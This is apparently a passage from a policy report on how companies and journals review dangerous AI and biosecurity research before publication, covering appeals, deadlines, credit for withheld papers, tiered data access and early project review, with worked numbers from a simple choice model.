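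*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) notes that some computer security conferences list types of research that call for ethical consideration, such as studies of human subjects. Authors can learn from such lists when to expect questions, but not which papers the reviewers would refuse.

The main objection to narrow criteria is that new dangers will fall outside them. Partnership on AI also warns that people can follow the letter of a superficial policy while ignoring its purpose. A company could keep a general power to stop papers that its criteria don't cover, but if it used that power often, researchers would stop relying on the criteria. Even precise measures of risk can discourage people, and a few workshop participants worried that such measures would deter research on countermeasures.

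### Deadlines and appeals

Partnership on AI notes that researchers may avoid drawing attention to risks because they fear that review will delay their paper and another team will publish first. In the choice model, the highest risk of refusal a researcher will accept falls from 12.5% to 6.7% when delay reduces a published paper's value by only 5%.

A deadline would limit that loss, but if papers can be published once it passes, a busy committee may let a dangerous one through. If they still need approval, the deadline does little to help authors. Reviewers short of time may also reject a paper because that feels safer. Partnership on AI suggests quickly identifying low-risk work so it can be published, which would leave reviewers more time for difficult cases.

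An appeal can make a researcher willing to start a dangerous-capability project if it has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose she faces a 15% risk of a mistaken refusal, which would normally lead her to choose the other project. If an appeal takes half a unit of effort and succeeds half the time, the dangerous-capability project is worth about 5.3 to her, slightly more than the alternative. The appeal has to succeed at least 23% of the time to change her mind. An appeal that almost never succeeds would look fair in a company's policy but have little effect on what people study.

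There is little evidence on either design in AI. The voluntary review scheme for American cryptographers offered prompt replies and appeals, but researchers could publish even if reviewers objected, so it shows little about the effects of a company's veto.

Appeals also need qualified reviewers who took no part in the first decision, so more people learn the dangerous details. A company could reduce that risk by using a small standing panel, but researchers would have little reason to trust it if its members all reported to the executive who had wanted the paper stopped.

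### Credit for papers that stay secret

If researchers received credit for restricted papers, a paper barred from publication would be worth more to its author. In the choice model, publication review would then be less likely to deter her from doing the research.

Partnership on AI suggests ways for an author who cannot yet publish a discovery to prove that she made it. She could post a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the paper. The code does not reveal the paper, but anyone can check that the two match once the paper is published. Alternatively, a journal could hold the paper and confirm the date, as *Physical Review* did for papers on nuclear fission.

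A dated hash can prove who was first, but not that the paper is good. Partnership on AI therefore also proposes that a journal or conference review the paper as usual, accept it, and then delay publication. The author would add the paper to a log of delayed publications that she could show to employers. This would help a doctoral student more than a hash would, though more people would have to read the paper. It works best when publication is only delayed, because an employer may not give much weight to a paper that will never be published.

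Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad suggested giving researchers academic credit for analysing the risks of their own work. They could register the analysis with a funder, an institution or a preprint server. Partnership on AI similarly wants research leaders to commend people who identify risks. It also warns reviewers not to judge a paper only by the dangers its author admits, because authors would then have reason to hide the serious ones.

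Credit for secret work also weakens the deterrence that review is meant to provide. If a paper barred from publication counts towards promotion, a researcher has less reason to avoid a project that should never happen. An employer could give credit only for projects a board approved at the start, so that nobody could earn it by ignoring the rules and producing something too dangerous to release.

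### Access for vetted readers

The journal *Science* used tiered access for the first time for the DNA-screening study, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the team, out of caution, had described the study too vaguely for other scientists to reproduce it. This nearly kept a useful warning out of the journal. Partnership on AI describes a similar problem, in which a team withholds its data for safety and has its paper rejected by a conference that requires open data.

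The solution was to let a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decide who has a legitimate need for the restricted data and software, as WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports. The authors published in a leading journal, and other scientists had a way to check the work. In the choice model, a restricted release works like a redaction because the author keeps most of the paper's value.

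One success backed by a well-known company does not show that others could do the same. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, led the project and endowed a nonprofit group to run the access system, according to The Tech. A speaker from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, told the workshop that managed access would be too expensive for independent academics and small start-ups. A university researcher with a dangerous result would need a funder or journal to pay for the vetting. To judge whether the arrangement still allows replication, we would also need to know how many outside scientists obtained the data and how long they waited.

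Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that tiered access would work, because "once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control". This is a serious problem for a prompt or a set of test questions, which a reader can copy in seconds, but less so for a tool that stays on its owner's computers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) argue that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use such tools.

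Tiers can also exclude people who have good reasons to want access. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the data for one of its models, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less useful to scientists who study viruses or develop vaccines. A student without a well-known supervisor may struggle to prove that she is a legitimate user, even if her project is the kind of follow-up the original authors would want.

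The DNA study was unusually well suited to tiered access because the team knew which companies could fix the problem. Partnership on AI points out that in AI it is often unclear whom to warn. A team that finds a weakness in one company's model can tell that company, but if many models share the weakness, the team may not know everyone who needs the details.

### Does early review only move deterrence forward?

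Reviewing projects before they start, rather than when the papers are finished, may prevent just as many projects but still be an improvement because more harmless work is published. Suppose that researchers have 100 harmless projects in mind. If review happens at the end, researchers never start 20 of them, reviewers bar eight of the 80 finished papers, and 72 are published. If a board makes binding decisions at the start, researchers do not apply for five projects, the board rejects 15 of the other 95, and all 80 remaining papers are published.

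Review prevents 20 projects in each case, so it deters the same amount of research. But early review leads to eight more papers, and nobody finishes a project only to learn that she cannot publish it. It also leaves a record of 15 refusals, which an auditor could count and the applicants could contest.

The board's approval adds eight papers only if its decision is final. If a second committee can still bar a tenth of the 80 finished papers, only 72 appear, and researchers who expect this may not apply. A board that distrusts alarming proposals could do more damage than a reviewer who blocks finished papers, because it would prevent research whose results a company could have used privately even if they were never published.

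Early review could also deter people who would never have worried about a late refusal. One Stanford researcher described setting aside two hours to think of "bad ways of using this technology" because the board would be reading the statement. The biologists surveyed in 2022 often said they had never considered misuse, and a similar exercise might lead some of them to drop a project that any journal would have accepted. Feilim Mac Gabhann, speaking for a discussion group at the workshop, hoped that researchers who understood the risks would be less inclined to pursue risky work. That would help only if they could tell which projects are dangerous, and people who have just learned about a risk may see it where it does not exist.
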